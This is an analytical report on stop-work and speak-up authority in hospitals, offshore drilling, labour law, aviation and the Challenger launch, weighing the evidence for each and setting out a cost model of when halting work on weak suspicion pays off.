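| Alert | What it covers | Share of alerts | Target for resolving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Serious harm, or a threat of it | About 1% | 24 hours |
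| Orange | Less severe problems, often across departments | About 8% | 72 hours |
| Yellow | Slips and hidden faults that could lead to an error | About 91% | One week |

Furman told Relias Media that employees must immediately halt any activity that could further harm the patient. They then report it through a hotline or online form. Because halting is a duty, a nurse who stops a colleague can say the hospital requires it. One of five patient safety specialists is always on call to take the report. For a red alert, the specialist contacts a senior executive, who goes to the scene and decides whether to take the people involved off work.

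The hospital made an alert difficult to dismiss. If the executive thought a report did not qualify, the question went to Furman, who took it to Kaplan if she was unsure. Overruling a member of staff therefore took at least two senior people. Since January 2007 the responsible executive has had to present each red alert to a committee of the hospital's board, and only the board can close it. Members have sometimes sent executives back for a better fix. Closing an alert means the hospital has repaired the underlying fault, so the patient's treatment may resume long before then. The published descriptions do not identify who decides when treatment can resume.

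### The nurse, the physician and the missing tests

One early case persuaded many employees that the hospital would back them. A nurse was about to give a patient chemotherapy when she noticed that two tests required by the protocol, a heart scan and a urine test, were missing. She told the physician, who ordered her to start anyway.

Accounts differ on what came next. In the Virginia Mason Institute's chapter by Kenney, the nurse phoned the chief of cancer services, Dr Jacobs, who told the physician that she was right. The physician then phoned the nurse and verbally abused her. She called Jacobs again, and he raised an alert about the physician's conduct. In the institute's case study *Embedding a System to Protect Patient Safety*, which dates the incident to 2005, the nurse raised an alert herself after the physician refused to stop. The leader who answered ordered him to stop, and she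 raised a second alert when the physician berated her. The case study lists Kenney's book as its source, so it may be a simplified retelling.

In both accounts, the hospital took the physician off duty while it investigated. According to Relias Media, he was an oncologist and also temporarily lost his right to admit patients.

The nurse did not halt the treatment on her authority alone in either version. In Kenney's version, she held back from giving the drug, which resembles the right to refuse, and a senior doctor then imposed the halt on the physician. The halt worked because someone who outranked the physician responded at once and took her side. She also had unusually firm grounds, since anyone could check the protocol and see that the tests were missing. The case is therefore weak evidence of how the hospital would have treated a nurse who had only a bad feeling about the patient.

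### Two deaths that nobody's stop prevented

In 2003 Daniel Hanson, a doctor at Virginia Mason, prescribed 25 milligrams a day of a heart drug for a frail, elderly patient. The pharmacist read the handwriting as 75. The patient's heart rate and blood pressure fell dangerously, and he died soon afterwards. When Hanson later showed the order to colleagues at a meeting, about half read it as 25 and the rest as 75. He had also used an abbreviation for "daily" that the Joint Commission had warned against. The hospital investigated and concluded that the clerk, the pharmacist and the nurse should each have stopped the order when they saw the abbreviation.

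Mary McClinton came to the hospital in November 2004 for treatment of a brain aneurysm. Three bowls on the table held contrast dye, salt solution and the antiseptic chlorhexidine, all clear liquids. A technician put the antiseptic in a syringe labelled as dye, and a doctor unknowingly injected it. She died 19 days later.

Caplan recalled that some people who had seen the set-up in that room beforehand had wondered whether it was safe but had not pursued the question. The hospital admitted in a memo, quoted in *Hospitals taking safety cues from manufacturers* (Smerd, 2007), that many staff had known of the hazard and of a simple way to prevent it.

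At the time, the hospital limited alerts to significant events. Someone who was uneasy about three bowls had no injury or near miss to report, so under that rule they had little reason to call. The hospital dropped the threshold three months after her death. It also put the antiseptic on a swab stick so that nobody can draw it into a syringe, and preventing that mistake no longer depends on anyone speaking up.

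### What the alert counts measure

The number of alerts grew quickly. Kenney's chapter gives a total of over 15,000 since 2002, and Virginia Mason Institute reports that the 50,000th came in September 2014. By the end of that year staff were raising an average of 879 a month, and the hospital was aiming for 1,000. General Motors' Oshawa plant, by contrast, was trying to reduce its cord pulls.

Among about 5,000 employees, 879 alerts a month is roughly one per person every six months. If the earlier share of red alerts still held, about nine a month were red. Many of the others probably reported problems that involved no activity to halt. One employee raised an alert because tape had come loose on a stair, and Furman's examples of yellow alerts include an out-of-date tuna sandwich. The total shows that staff were willing to report problems, but it greatly overstates how often they stopped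 a colleague's work. Neither the chapter nor the case study gives the number of those stops, or how many were false alarms.

The hospital also reports that liability claims fell by 74% between May 2005 and May 2015, and that its spending on liability insurance fell by 26% from 2007 to 2008 and by another 12% the following year. In its 2013 safety survey, 80% of answers indicated that staff speak up freely when they see a risk to patients.

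These figures come from the hospital and its institute, which promotes its methods, and they have no comparison group. Claims may have fallen for reasons unrelated to stopping. Furman said that patients sue mainly because they want an apology and want to protect others, and the hospital had begun to disclose errors, apologise and pay the extra costs. It had also tied executives' pay to safety. *A critical review of the research literature on Six Sigma, Lean* found that most of the American hospital studies of Toyota-style methods it examined lacked statistical analysis or a comparison group, so outside events could have caused the improvements.

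### Nurses and catheters in Michigan

The Michigan project gave staff a narrower power and measured a clearer outcome. Intensive care patients often need a central venous catheter, a tube that runs into a large vein, and bacteria can enter the blood along it. In *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU*, Pronovost and colleagues (2006) asked clinicians to follow five practices: wash their hands, cover the patient and themselves with sterile barriers, clean the skin with chlorhexidine, avoid the groin where possible, and remove catheters that were no longer needed.

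A nurse watched the doctor insert the catheter and went through a checklist. If the doctor broke one of the rules, the nurse could stop the insertion, except in an emergency.

A nurse's power to stop an insertion when the doctor skips a step is much easier to use than a general right to halt treatment. She can see whether a step was skipped, so she does not have to judge whether the patient is in danger. Only that insertion stops, and it can usually continue once the doctor has done the step properly, so a mistaken stop delays the procedure by a few minutes.

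The project reported data from 103 intensive care units, covering 375,757 catheter-days (one patient with one catheter for one day). The average infection rate was 7.7 per 1,000 catheter-days at the start and 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero within three months. The averages were higher than the medians because a few units had many infections. After adjusting for differences between hospitals, Pronovost and colleagues estimated that the rate had fallen by about two-thirds.

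Those are large improvements, but the nurses' power to halt a procedure was only one of several changes. The units also kept the supplies together in a cart, reviewed every day whether each patient still needed a catheter, received regular reports of their infection rates, and worked on their general safety culture. The project had no control group.

*Eliminating catheter-related bloodstream infections in the intensive care unit* (Berenholtz et al., 2004) describes five changes made in an intensive care unit at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore, including letting nurses stop a catheter insertion. Infections in the unit fell from 11.3 per 1,000 catheter-days to zero in just under five years. In a comparison unit they fell from 5.7 to 1.6, which was not statistically significant. The comparison strengthens the case for the five changes together, but both units were in one hospital, and the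 study cannot show how much the nurses' authority added to the other four changes.

England later ran a similar programme. Bion and colleagues (2013), in *'Matching Michigan'*, reported that infections in adult intensive care units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter-days. But the decline did not speed up after staff were trained, and infections acquired before intensive care fell in parallel. Bion and colleagues thought the improvement was probably part of a wider trend. A similar trend may explain some of Michigan's gain, but it is unlikely to explain all of it because infections there fell so fast.

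### Evidence on surgical checklists

Researchers have tested the surgical checklist on far more patients, with mixed results. The figures below compare rates before and after hospitals introduced it or, for the randomised trial, without and with it.

| Study | Design | Deaths | Complications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, 2009 | Before and after; 8 hospitals, 7,688 patients | 1.5% to 0.8% | 11.0% to 7.0% |
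| Urbach and colleagues, 2014 | Before and after; 101 hospitals, 215,711 procedures | 0.71% to 0.65% (not significant) | 3.86% to 3.82% (not significant) |
| Haugen and colleagues, 2015 | Randomised order of introduction; 2 hospitals, 4,475 procedures | 1.6% to 1.0% (not significant) | 19.9% to 11.5% |

Haynes and colleagues tested the checklist in eight cities, in rich and poor countries. Their results made it famous, and WHO's manual relies on them. But the study compared each hospital with itself at an earlier date, so the checklist would get credit for any other improvements in the meantime.

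Urbach and colleagues compared deaths at hospitals in Ontario, Canada, in the three months before each adopted a checklist and the three months after. They estimated that the odds of death afterwards were 0.91 times the earlier level, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.80 to 1.03. This is compatible with anything from a fall of a fifth to a slight rise, but it is hard to reconcile with deaths falling by almost half, as they did in the eight hospitals.

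One reason may be that Ontario's patients were already about half as likely to die, which left less to gain. Lucian Leape, a Harvard surgeon and patient safety researcher, wrote in an editorial published with the study that the checklist most likely failed because teams had not really used it. Staff can fill in a form that the hospital requires without anyone in the room listening to the answers.

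The trial by Haugen and colleagues in Norway has the strongest design of the three. They introduced the checklist to surgical specialties one after another in random order, so specialties still waiting for it served as controls. Complications fell sharply, but the trial covered only two hospitals and few patients died, so it could not establish whether the checklist saved lives.

### Why the studies cannot isolate the right to stop

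The checklist could have reduced harm without anyone holding up an operation. In the study by Haynes and colleagues, the share of patients who received all six tracked safety measures, including antibiotics at the right time and a pulse oximeter, rose from 34.2% to 56.7%. A patient who gets an antibiotic because a nurse reads out a question benefits even if no one objects. Introducing everyone by name may also help the team work together later in the operation.

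None of the three checklist studies set out to compare teams that had an explicit right to hold up the operation with teams that used the same checklist without that right. They also did not report how often someone held up a case, what that person had noticed, or whether the concern was correct. A hospital where nurses stopped ten operations would therefore look the same as one where nobody stopped any. The failure in Ontario is not evidence against the right to stop, because nobody knows how many staff there thought they had it.

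A trial could separate the effect of the checklist from the effect of the right to halt a procedure. Every hospital would use the same checklist, and a randomly chosen half would also tell all staff in writing that they could halt a procedure. The effect on deaths would be hard to measure because deaths are rare. If 0.7% of patients die and the added right cut that by a tenth, a trial that randomized individual patients would need more than 200,000 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Randomizing whole hospitals would require even more.

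A study that counted halts would need far fewer operations. Researchers could record each halt, how long it lasted and whether the team found a real problem, such as a wrong site or a missing implant. Trials of speaking-up training already measure whether staff voice a concern at all, which comes before any halt.

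## How much evidence a person needs before stopping work

Rules on stopping work differ in how much evidence they require. A nurse who sees a doctor skip a step while inserting a catheter has stronger evidence for stopping the procedure than a colleague who only thinks the patient looks unwell. The weakest standard is any suspicion, which is all Toyota expects of a worker who pulls the cord. Above it come reasonable belief, imminent danger and proof. Workplace safety law mostly uses reasonable belief and imminent danger, and none of the laws described here requires workers to prove a danger before they step back from it.

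These standards set both how sure a person must be and how serious the danger must be. "Imminent danger" describes how bad the harm would be and how soon it might come. Someone can reasonably suspect an imminent danger while being far from certain of it, so two rules that use the phrase can require very different amounts of evidence.

### Reasonable belief in Canada

The *Canada Labour Code* (1985) says an employee in a federally regulated industry may refuse a task if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that it endangers them or another employee. The code defines danger as anything that could reasonably be expected to be "an imminent or serious threat" to someone's life or health before anyone can correct it.

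The Government of Canada's *Definition of "Danger"* (2014), which guides the officials who apply this test, does not require proof that the same circumstances have already injured someone. The opinion of an ordinary witness with the necessary experience can count as evidence, and so can a reasonable inference from known facts, but speculation cannot.

Until October 2014, the code's definition of danger included potential hazards and future activities that could reasonably be expected to cause injury or illness (Government of Canada, *Canada Labour Code*, 2003). Parliament then limited the definition to imminent or serious threats, so an employee who was just as sure as before that a task would hurt someone might no longer have grounds to refuse it.

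A refusal goes through up to five steps:

1. The employee refuses and tells the employer without delay. The employer investigates immediately, with the employee present, and writes a report.
2. If that does not settle the matter, the employee may keep refusing and report to the workplace safety committee. One committee member from the staff and one from management investigate, again with the employee present, and give the employer a written report.
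3. The employer decides whether there is a danger. It may also accept that there is one but conclude that the code does not allow a refusal in the circumstances.
4. If the employee still disagrees, the employer must inform a federal official whom the code calls the Head. The Head investigates unless the matter is trivial, in bad faith or better suited to another procedure.
5. If the Head finds a danger, the employee may refuse until the employer has complied with the Head's directions. If not, the right to refuse ends, and the employee has ten days to appeal to the labour board.

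An employee can begin refusing work based only on their own belief, but cannot keep refusing indefinitely on that basis. An employee who appeals has to return to the task while the board considers the appeal.

While the Head investigates, the employer can assign the job to someone else who is qualified and knows about the refusal and the reasons for it, if the employer has reasonable grounds to think that person will be safe. PSAC's union guide *Right to refuse dangerous work* quotes a stricter directive for the federal public service. Managers may not give the task to anyone else until they have notified the labour minister that the employee is still refusing, so one person's refusal halts the task until then.

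The code also sets a much higher standard for penalising someone who was wrong. Unless a collective agreement provides otherwise, everyone affected by the stoppage keeps their pay until work resumes or the shift ends. The employer can reclaim the money only if the person who refused knew the refusal was unwarranted, and only after that person has exhausted every appeal.

### Imminent danger offshore

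US regulators issued the offshore stop-work rule, 30 CFR 250.1930, in 2013, three years after the Deepwater Horizon blowout. It gives all personnel, including contractors, the authority to stop work. The eCFR text also describes this as a "responsibility", so stopping is a duty, as it is at Virginia Mason.

Stopping work requires less evidence than the phrase "imminent danger" implies. It is enough that a reasonable person could expect serious harm, and the rule's definition sets no limit on how soon that harm must come. A crew member who sees a badly worn lifting cable can stop work without believing that it will snap in the next hour.

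Work may resume when the person with ultimate work authority determines that the danger "does not exist or no longer exists". The words "does not exist" cover false stops: if the crew member was mistaken, the person in authority can order the restart without any repairs. When several rigs are attached and working together, the company must name one person with this authority over all of them.

The rule requires a written record of the decision to restart work but not of what the person who stopped it had seen, so a company could comply and still learn little about which concerns tend to be justified. The other paperwork is meant to make people aware of their right to stop work. Stop-work procedures must appear in every job safety analysis, the written breakdown of a job's steps and hazards that the crew signs. The company must also train new arrivals in the procedures and keep the training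 records for two years.

### The American right to refuse

Outside industries with their own rules, American workers need stronger grounds for refusing work. Under the federal regulation, 29 CFR 1977.12 (reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Exercise of any right afforded by the Act*), they generally have no right to walk off the job because of potentially unsafe conditions. They should instead tell the employer, who will ordinarily correct the problem, or ask for an inspection.

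The exception is the narrow right that OSHA's four conditions describe. FindLaw's *Exercise of any right afforded by the Act* reproduces the wording, which limits the right to workers who have "no reasonable alternative" and whose sincere fear a reasonable person would share. OSHA also checks whether the worker had a safe alternative assignment.

*Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall* (1980), the United States Supreme Court case that established the right to refuse dangerous work, involved a great deal of evidence. The danger was a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor of an appliance factory in Marion, Ohio. It caught parts that fell from overhead conveyors, and maintenance workers had to climb up and clear it. Several had fallen partly through, and one had fallen to the floor and survived. In June 1974 another fell through and died.

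Whirlpool was already installing stronger mesh. After the death it made some repairs and forbade workers to step on the screen or its frame. Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, two maintenance workers, still thought the screen was unsafe. They complained to the maintenance superintendent on 7 July and to the safety director on 9 July, and Deemer phoned OSHA the same day. On the next night's shift, their foreman walked on some of the frames and then ordered the two men to work on a section of the old screen. When they refused, the company sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours and reprimanded them in writing.

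The trial court found that the workers' fear was genuine, the danger was real and they had no reasonable alternative. But it decided that the Labor Department had gone beyond the law in writing the regulation. The Supreme Court upheld the regulation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor and the Supreme Court* (1981) reports that the decision was unanimous and adds that employers need not pay workers for the time they refuse to work.

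Congress had rejected a proposal to let the Labor Department temporarily shut down all or part of a plant in an emergency, and Whirlpool could cite this as a sign that Congress did not want such powers. The United States Supreme Court upheld the regulation, partly because it was narrow. It gave officials no new authority, and it let workers avoid a danger but not order the employer to fix it.

The international standard, the International Labour Organisation's *Occupational Safety and Health Convention* (1981), has a similar gap between what a worker believes and what is true. It protects workers who leave a situation that they have "reasonable justification to believe" is an imminent and serious danger to their own life or health. They must report it to their supervisor immediately. Until the employer has taken any remedial action needed, it cannot order them back if such a danger continues.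 A worker who was reasonable but mistaken is therefore protected from punishment for leaving, but has no right to stay away.

Most of these rights apply only when the work threatens the person refusing it or, at most, a colleague, so they would not protect an AI tester who is worried about a model's users. Some laws also cover danger to other people. OSHA's *Protection for Refusal to Perform Tasks* explains that American seamen can refuse duties that they reasonably fear would seriously injure other seamen or the public. In British Columbia, according to Mondaq's *Right to refuse unsafe work*, workers can refuse if they have reasonable cause to believe that the work would create an "undue hazard" to any person.

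### Higher standards for wider and longer stops

Rules tend to require more evidence when a stop costs more or binds more people. For example, under the U.S. Code's *Procedures to counteract dangerous conditions*, a federal mine inspector who finds an imminent danger determines how much of the mine it affects and orders people out of that area. One miner's suspicion is not enough for such an order, which requires a trained official to have inspected the place.

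| Rule | Who judges, and on what grounds | What stops | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota's andon | A worker who suspects any problem | The line, if nobody clears the problem by the fixed position | Until the problem is resolved |
| Canadian refusal | An employee with reasonable cause to believe in a danger | That employee's task | Until officials or the employer resolve it |
| American refusal | A worker whose fear of death or serious injury a reasonable person would share | That worker's task | While the danger lasts and there is no time for other remedies |
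| Offshore stop-work | Anyone who sees what could reasonably be expected to cause grave harm | The dangerous work, whoever is doing it | Until the ultimate work authority clears it |
| American mine order | An inspector who finds an imminent danger | All but exempted work in the affected area | Until an inspector finds that the danger has gone |

The American right to refuse is an exception because it sets a demanding test but halts only one person's work. One likely reason is that the law imposes it on employers, whereas Toyota chose its own rule and can rely on team leaders to deal with mistaken pulls. The pattern is clearer between stages of a single system, such as Canada's, where workers need only reasonable cause to begin a refusal but need an official to find that there is a danger if they want to continue it after the investigation.

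The Canadian code also bars employees from refusing work if doing so would directly endanger another person. On a ship under way or an aircraft in operation, they must report the danger to the person in charge, who decides whether they may stop. If that person says no, they must keep working until the ship has docked or the flight has ended.

### Why proof is not demanded

A simple calculation explains why demanding proof is usually a mistake. Let *p* be the chance that the worry is right. Let *r* be the chance that a stop finds the defect if there is one, *L* the loss that finding it would avoid, and *C* the cost of the stop. The company pays *C* every time, whether or not anything is wrong. It avoids the loss only if the worry is right and the check finds the problem, so the average saving is *p* × *r* × *L*. Stopping pays when

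*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C* / (*r* × *L*).

Suppose the loss would be 200 times the cost of the stop (*L* = 200, *C* = 1) and the check finds half of real defects (*r* = 0.5). The threshold is then 1 / (0.5 × 200), or 1%. One hundred stops at that threshold would cost 100 units. On average, 99 would be false alarms and one would involve a real defect. The check would have a 50% chance of finding that defect and saving 200 units, so the expected saving would also be 100 units and the company would break even.

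A manager who waited until they were 95% sure of a defect would let work continue when the chance was 30%. Stopping would prevent an average loss of 30 units and cause a loss of one, so continuing would leave the manager 29 units worse off on average. The evidence the manager is waiting for also often comes from an inspection that can happen only if work stops. If work continues, that evidence may not appear until there is an accident.

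The same formula explains why bigger stops require more evidence. If a halt idled ten times as many people and *C* rose to 10, the threshold would rise from 1% to 10%. A shorter stop lowers the threshold, as long as the check stays good enough.

| Stop, with *L* = 200 | *C* | *r* | Chance of a real problem needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-length | 1 | 0.5 | 1% |
| Quarter-length, equally good check | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25% |
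| Quarter-length, weaker check | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.42% |
| Quarter-length, much weaker check | 0.25 | 0.1 | 1.25% |
| Ten times as costly | 10 | 0.5 | 10% |

Cutting the stop to a quarter of its length lowers the evidence threshold only if *r* stays above 0.125. Below that, the checkers have so little time that the shorter stop requires stronger evidence than the full one.

The shorter stop has a lower threshold, but it isn't always the better choice. Where *r* is 0.3, a full-length stop becomes better than a quarter-length one once the chance of a real problem passes about 1.9%. At a 1% chance, the full stop breaks even and the short one gains 0.35 units. At 5%, the full stop gains 4 units and the short one only 2.75. This favours starting with a brief check when the suspicion is weak and extending it if the check makes the worry more credible.

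The numbers are harder to estimate in practice. Nobody can say whether a vague unease has a 1% or a 5% chance of being right, and people who want to stop may overestimate *L* while managers overestimate *C*. A company also bears the cost of a delay at once, while its customers may bear much of the later harm. The formula is most useful when small differences in the estimates don't change the answer. If a loss would be thousands of times worse than a short delay, delaying is the better choice for almost any sensible guess at *p*.

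### When nobody knows what to look for

The argument for stopping on weak evidence fails if the check is very unlikely to find the problem. Suppose launching with the problem would lose *L* = 200 and stopping costs *C* = 1. If the check has a 50% chance of finding a real problem (*r* = 0.5), stopping breaks even when the problem is 1% likely to exist. That threshold rises to 10% at *r* = 0.05 and 50% at *r* = 0.01. At *r* = 0.005, stopping breaks even only if the problem certainly exists, and below that it loses money on average however good the evidence is.

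A serious objection to acting on vague concerns is that they can be hard to investigate. A worker who has trouble fastening a seat belt has shown the team leader where to look. But if a tester thinks a model is slightly off and cannot give an example or describe a pattern, investigators have to search an enormous range of possible conversations. They might spend a week on it and learn nothing, even if the tester is right.

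A stop can prevent the loss even when nobody finds the cause. An operating team can move a patient to another room if the equipment seems faulty, and a software company can keep using the old version. In such cases *r* should include the chance that the alternative avoids the harm. But if the company has already decided to go ahead with the same product after the stop, stopping only delays the loss.

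Whether a suspicion can be tested matters more than people might expect, and how strong it is matters less. A weak suspicion that somebody can check in an hour may justify a stop when a stronger one with no known check does not. One easy way to increase *r* is to ask the person who raised the concern what would change their mind.

### The night before the Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in a joint of one of its booster rockets. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had warned NASA that the cold might stop the seals from working.

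The Presidential Commission that investigated the Challenger accident reported that Thiokol first advised in writing against launching below 53°F, the temperature of the seals on the coldest previous flight. The forecast was much colder. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told the Commission that NASA asked for a reassessment and for more data to show that temperature alone was a more serious concern. Thiokol's staff in Utah asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about half an hour. They returned, said the temperature data were "inconclusive", and therefore recommended launching.

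Inconclusive data is a reason to launch only if the people who want to stop have to prove the danger. If those who wanted to launch had been required to show that it was safe, the same data would have been a reason to wait. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, had supported the engineers and then changed his mind. He later testified that they had been trying to prove that the motor would not work and could not do it. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers who remained opposed, testified that he had no data to quantify his concern but knew that the cold was a move "away from goodness".

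The break-even calculation supports the engineers. Warm weather would probably have protected the seals even if nobody knew exactly how cold affected them, so *r* can be set to 1. If losing the shuttle and its crew was 1,000 times as bad as one day's delay, waiting a day for warmer weather would have been worthwhile at any chance of disaster above 0.1%. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster programme for NASA, had a better objection than the loss of one day. He complained that Thiokol was proposing a new temperature limit on the eve of a launch, and such a limit could have delayed winter flights for weeks. But even for a 30-day wait, the threshold would have been only 3%.

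The Presidential Commission put much of the blame for the "flawed" decision on what the decision-makers did not know. They did not know about the written advice or that Thiokol's engineers still opposed the launch, and they did not clearly understand that Rockwell, another contractor, thought ice on the launch pad made it unsafe. The commission concluded that they would very probably not have launched if they had known all the facts. Accepting weaker evidence as grounds for stopping does little good if the decision-makers never hear the warning.

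Historians also dispute the popular account that managers, under pressure to launch, knowingly overrode the engineers. The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the managers had followed NASA's normal rules. Over several years, both engineers and managers had come to accept damage to the seals, and she called this gradual acceptance the normalisation of deviance. NASA's reviewers routinely expected engineers to support their claims with numbers, and Thiokol's case was weak by that standard. Its engineers had based their proposed temperature limit on the coldest flight so far, without calculating when the seals would fail, and hot gas had also leaked past the seals on a flight at 75°F.

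In Vaughan's account, the managers are less to blame and the standard of evidence matters more. If the demand for data was routine, more cautious managers might not have stopped the launch either. The engineers needed a rule, agreed before that night, that experienced judgment, even without numbers, was enough to hold the launch until the weather warmed.

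## Why people with the authority to stop often do not use it

Anyone aboard the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, could halt a job they thought was unsafe, without having to supply the kind of data NASA wanted from the Challenger engineers. Nobody used that authority on 20 April 2010, and the well blew out that night, killing eleven men. Airline pilots are required to abandon a landing if the approach isn't going to plan, but they do so in about 3% of such cases.

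The rig crew apparently did not recognise the danger, whereas pilots can usually see that they are outside the limits. Other workers see a danger but keep quiet because they fear for their jobs, defer to someone senior, or assume a colleague will act.

### What the Deepwater Horizon crew saw

BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig and Halliburton had cemented the well. All three had stop-work policies, according to the official investigation, *Report Regarding the Causes of the April 20, 2010 Macondo Well Blowout* (2011), by BOEMRE, the agency that then regulated offshore drilling. Transocean's policy imposed an "obligation to interrupt an operation to prevent an incident from occurring". Every witness who testified knew about the authority to stop work.

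The crew had a reason to stop that evening. They checked the cement that had to keep oil and gas out of the well with a negative test, which reduces the pressure in the well to see whether anything flows in. The pressure in the drill pipe did not match the pressure in a second pipe, the kill line. BOEMRE called this a serious anomaly. The crew discussed it, ran a second test on the kill line and attributed the difference to a "bladder effect", a theory that later proved unfounded. They watched the kill line for 30 minutes, saw no flow, and at about 7:45 p.m. decided that the cement had passed, when it had failed. They did not realise that the well was flowing until 9:42 p.m., when drilling mud was already shooting up the derrick.

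BOEMRE's investigators listed the crew's failure to stop work as a contributing cause of the Deepwater Horizon blowout, but found no evidence that the crew were aware of the anomalies. Since they had discussed the pressure reading at length, both findings can be true only if the crew saw the reading and did not take it as a sign of danger. Stop-work authority does not help in that situation, because somebody has to be worried to use it.

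Transocean already knew that its crews could miss hazards. In March 2010 its rig manager wrote to BP that he had asked the crew for ideas on teaching hazard recognition, and nobody could think of anything they had not already tried. The same month, auditors from Lloyd's Register warned that front-line crews "don't always know what they don't know". They also found strong trust between the crews on the Deepwater Horizon, so trust was evidently not enough.

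A written definition of a failed test might have helped more. Donald Holmstrom, a former official of the US Chemical Safety Board, said at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Barriers to Effective Worker Empowerment* (2018) that procedures on the rig often did not specify what would count as a failed test. If they had, a mismatch in pressure could have stopped the job even if no one felt uneasy. The US Chemical Safety Board (2016) similarly argued that losing a critical barrier should be enough to stop work, even when the danger is not imminent.

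There were also pressures against stopping. Transocean based 60% of its rig employees' bonuses on cost-related items and 20% on safety. Twelve of the 13 evaluations of BP staff that BOEMRE reviewed counted cost savings as a measure of performance. In a safety review shortly before the accident, only 46.3% of participants felt they could report a risky mistake of their own without fear of reprisal. These pressures may have affected how readily people accepted the harmless explanation. But if the crew sincerely believed the test had passed, fear of reporting a problem would not explain why they continued.

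### Pilots who land anyway

Airlines require an aircraft coming in to land to be within set limits for speed, rate of descent, and flap and landing gear position by a certain height. If it isn't, the approach is unstable and the pilots should go around, which means climbing away and trying again. Many airlines promise not to blame pilots for going around.

The Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) reported that about 4% of approaches are unstable and that pilots go around in only about 3% of those, continuing the rest. The 3% is a rounded industry estimate, and it depends on the limits that define an unstable approach. An aircraft that is slightly too fast counts as unstable, as does one that is far too high and fast, so pilots may go around more often when the approach is really bad.

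Even so, pilots usually continue an unstable approach instead of going around. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* calls failure to go around the number one risk factor in approach and landing accidents. The Foundation also studied 16 years of runway excursions, in which an aircraft runs off the runway, and concluded that going around could have prevented 83% of them.

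Pilots probably carry on because almost all of the 38,800 aircraft land safely. Each safe landing makes the limits look stricter than they need to be. NASA's staff came to accept damaged seals in much the same way. A pilot who goes around is certain to use more fuel and time, in order to avoid an accident that was unlikely on that flight. The manoeuvre is also "not without risk" itself, as the Flight Safety Foundation warns.

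### Fear of what happens afterwards

The clearest accounts of fear come from workplaces where people recognised the danger. In November 2012 an explosion killed workers on a Black Elk Energy production platform in the Gulf of Mexico. All 24 people aboard worked for contractors, and the offshore regulator found that they had not stopped the work because they feared losing their jobs. After a 1999 fire at the Tosco Avon refinery in California, workers told the U.S. Chemical Safety Board about economic and production pressure not to stop. A contractor's fear of being replaced is easy to believe, although people explaining their silence after an accident have some reason to blame their employer.

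The problem may extend well beyond places that have had accidents. Safety+Health reported a poll of 2,600 workers in 14 countries by the RAD Group, a Texas consulting firm. Nearly all said their workplace had a stop-work policy, yet more than 60% said they would not speak up or intervene if they saw something unsafe. Some feared punishment, while others expected colleagues to ostracise them or knew that another department would have to speed up to make up for lost production. The 60% is a rough indication at best, because the firm advises companies on this problem and the workers were predicting their own behaviour.

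The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thinks the duty to stop work under the US offshore rule puts workers at risk either way, since a manager can criticise them for stopping and an investigator can blame them for not stopping. It warned that some may avoid looking closely at risky work so that nobody can accuse them later of failing to stop it. Under Norwegian law, by contrast, an elected safety representative can halt dangerous work and is not liable for the resulting losses. British regulations give safety representatives powers but no duty to use them.

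At Virginia Mason, though, nurses could cite a similar duty when a doctor got angry. Such a duty helps someone who has already decided to stop, but it may do harm when someone is unsure and would rather not know whether there is a problem.

Workers may also be less willing to stop a job if the company controls the restart. Offshore in the United States, management appoints the person who decides when work can resume, so a worker may expect the company to overrule them within minutes. In Norway, when a safety representative halts work, the labour inspection authority decides when it can resume. Regulators in Britain and Australia can also settle disputes over restarting. The Board wanted a US regulator to have a similar role, though it expected good companies to need one only rarely.

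### Rank and the other people present

*Good Catch in the Operating Room* (Day and Paige, 2019) describes a 46-year-old woman's back surgery. Halfway through, the anaesthetist saw the patient's blood pressure dropping and told the surgeon, who could see no heavy bleeding and carried on. The anaesthetist gave fluids, but the pressure kept falling. She then told him, "I think we have an unsafe situation," and said they should stop and find out what was wrong. He stopped and found that a fragment of his cutting tool had broken off. The damaged blade had torn a large artery, and the patient was bleeding into her pelvis. The patient recovered.

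The anaesthetist was a senior specialist and could see the pressure falling on a monitor, but she still needed two attempts to get the surgeon to stop. She was also relying on him to stop, and if he had refused, her next step would have been to call in someone with more authority while the patient went on bleeding. A student nurse with only a vague worry would have had a much harder time.

Having more people present can make an objection less likely. An article from IRMI, which publishes material on insurance and risk, explains why stop-work policies are underused by citing experiments by the psychologists Darley and Latané. In one, 70% of participants helped a woman in distress when they were the only witness, but only about 40% helped when others were there. Each person can assume that somebody else will deal with the problem. People also look to those around them to judge whether anything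 is wrong, and if everyone is waiting to see how the others react, they all look calm.

Those participants were in a laboratory, while members of a drilling crew or surgical team know one another and have assigned jobs. The second effect may still apply to the rig, where several people discussed a strange reading and settled on a reassuring explanation, though BOEMRE's investigators did not test this. The first effect is easier to counter. The Michigan project assigned one nurse to watch each catheter insertion, so she could not assume that stopping the doctor was someone else's job.

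### Where stopping is ordinary

Studies of everyday work suggest that courage matters less than the accident reports imply. In *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done*, Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) held ten focus groups with liquefied petroleum gas workers, who had formal authority to stop unsafe tasks. They concluded that stopping depended not only on an individual's willingness but also on experience, job security, credibility with colleagues and support from the team. A written policy helped too, because workers could cite it as their reason. Focus groups cannot show how often each of these influences keeps a worker from stopping a task.

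*Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) draws on three months that Havinga, a researcher at Griffith University in Australia, spent at a water company, where he rode along with six repair crews. The crews often stopped jobs. On more than half of the days he observed, a crew left at least one job unfinished and handed it back to the dispatchers. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs.

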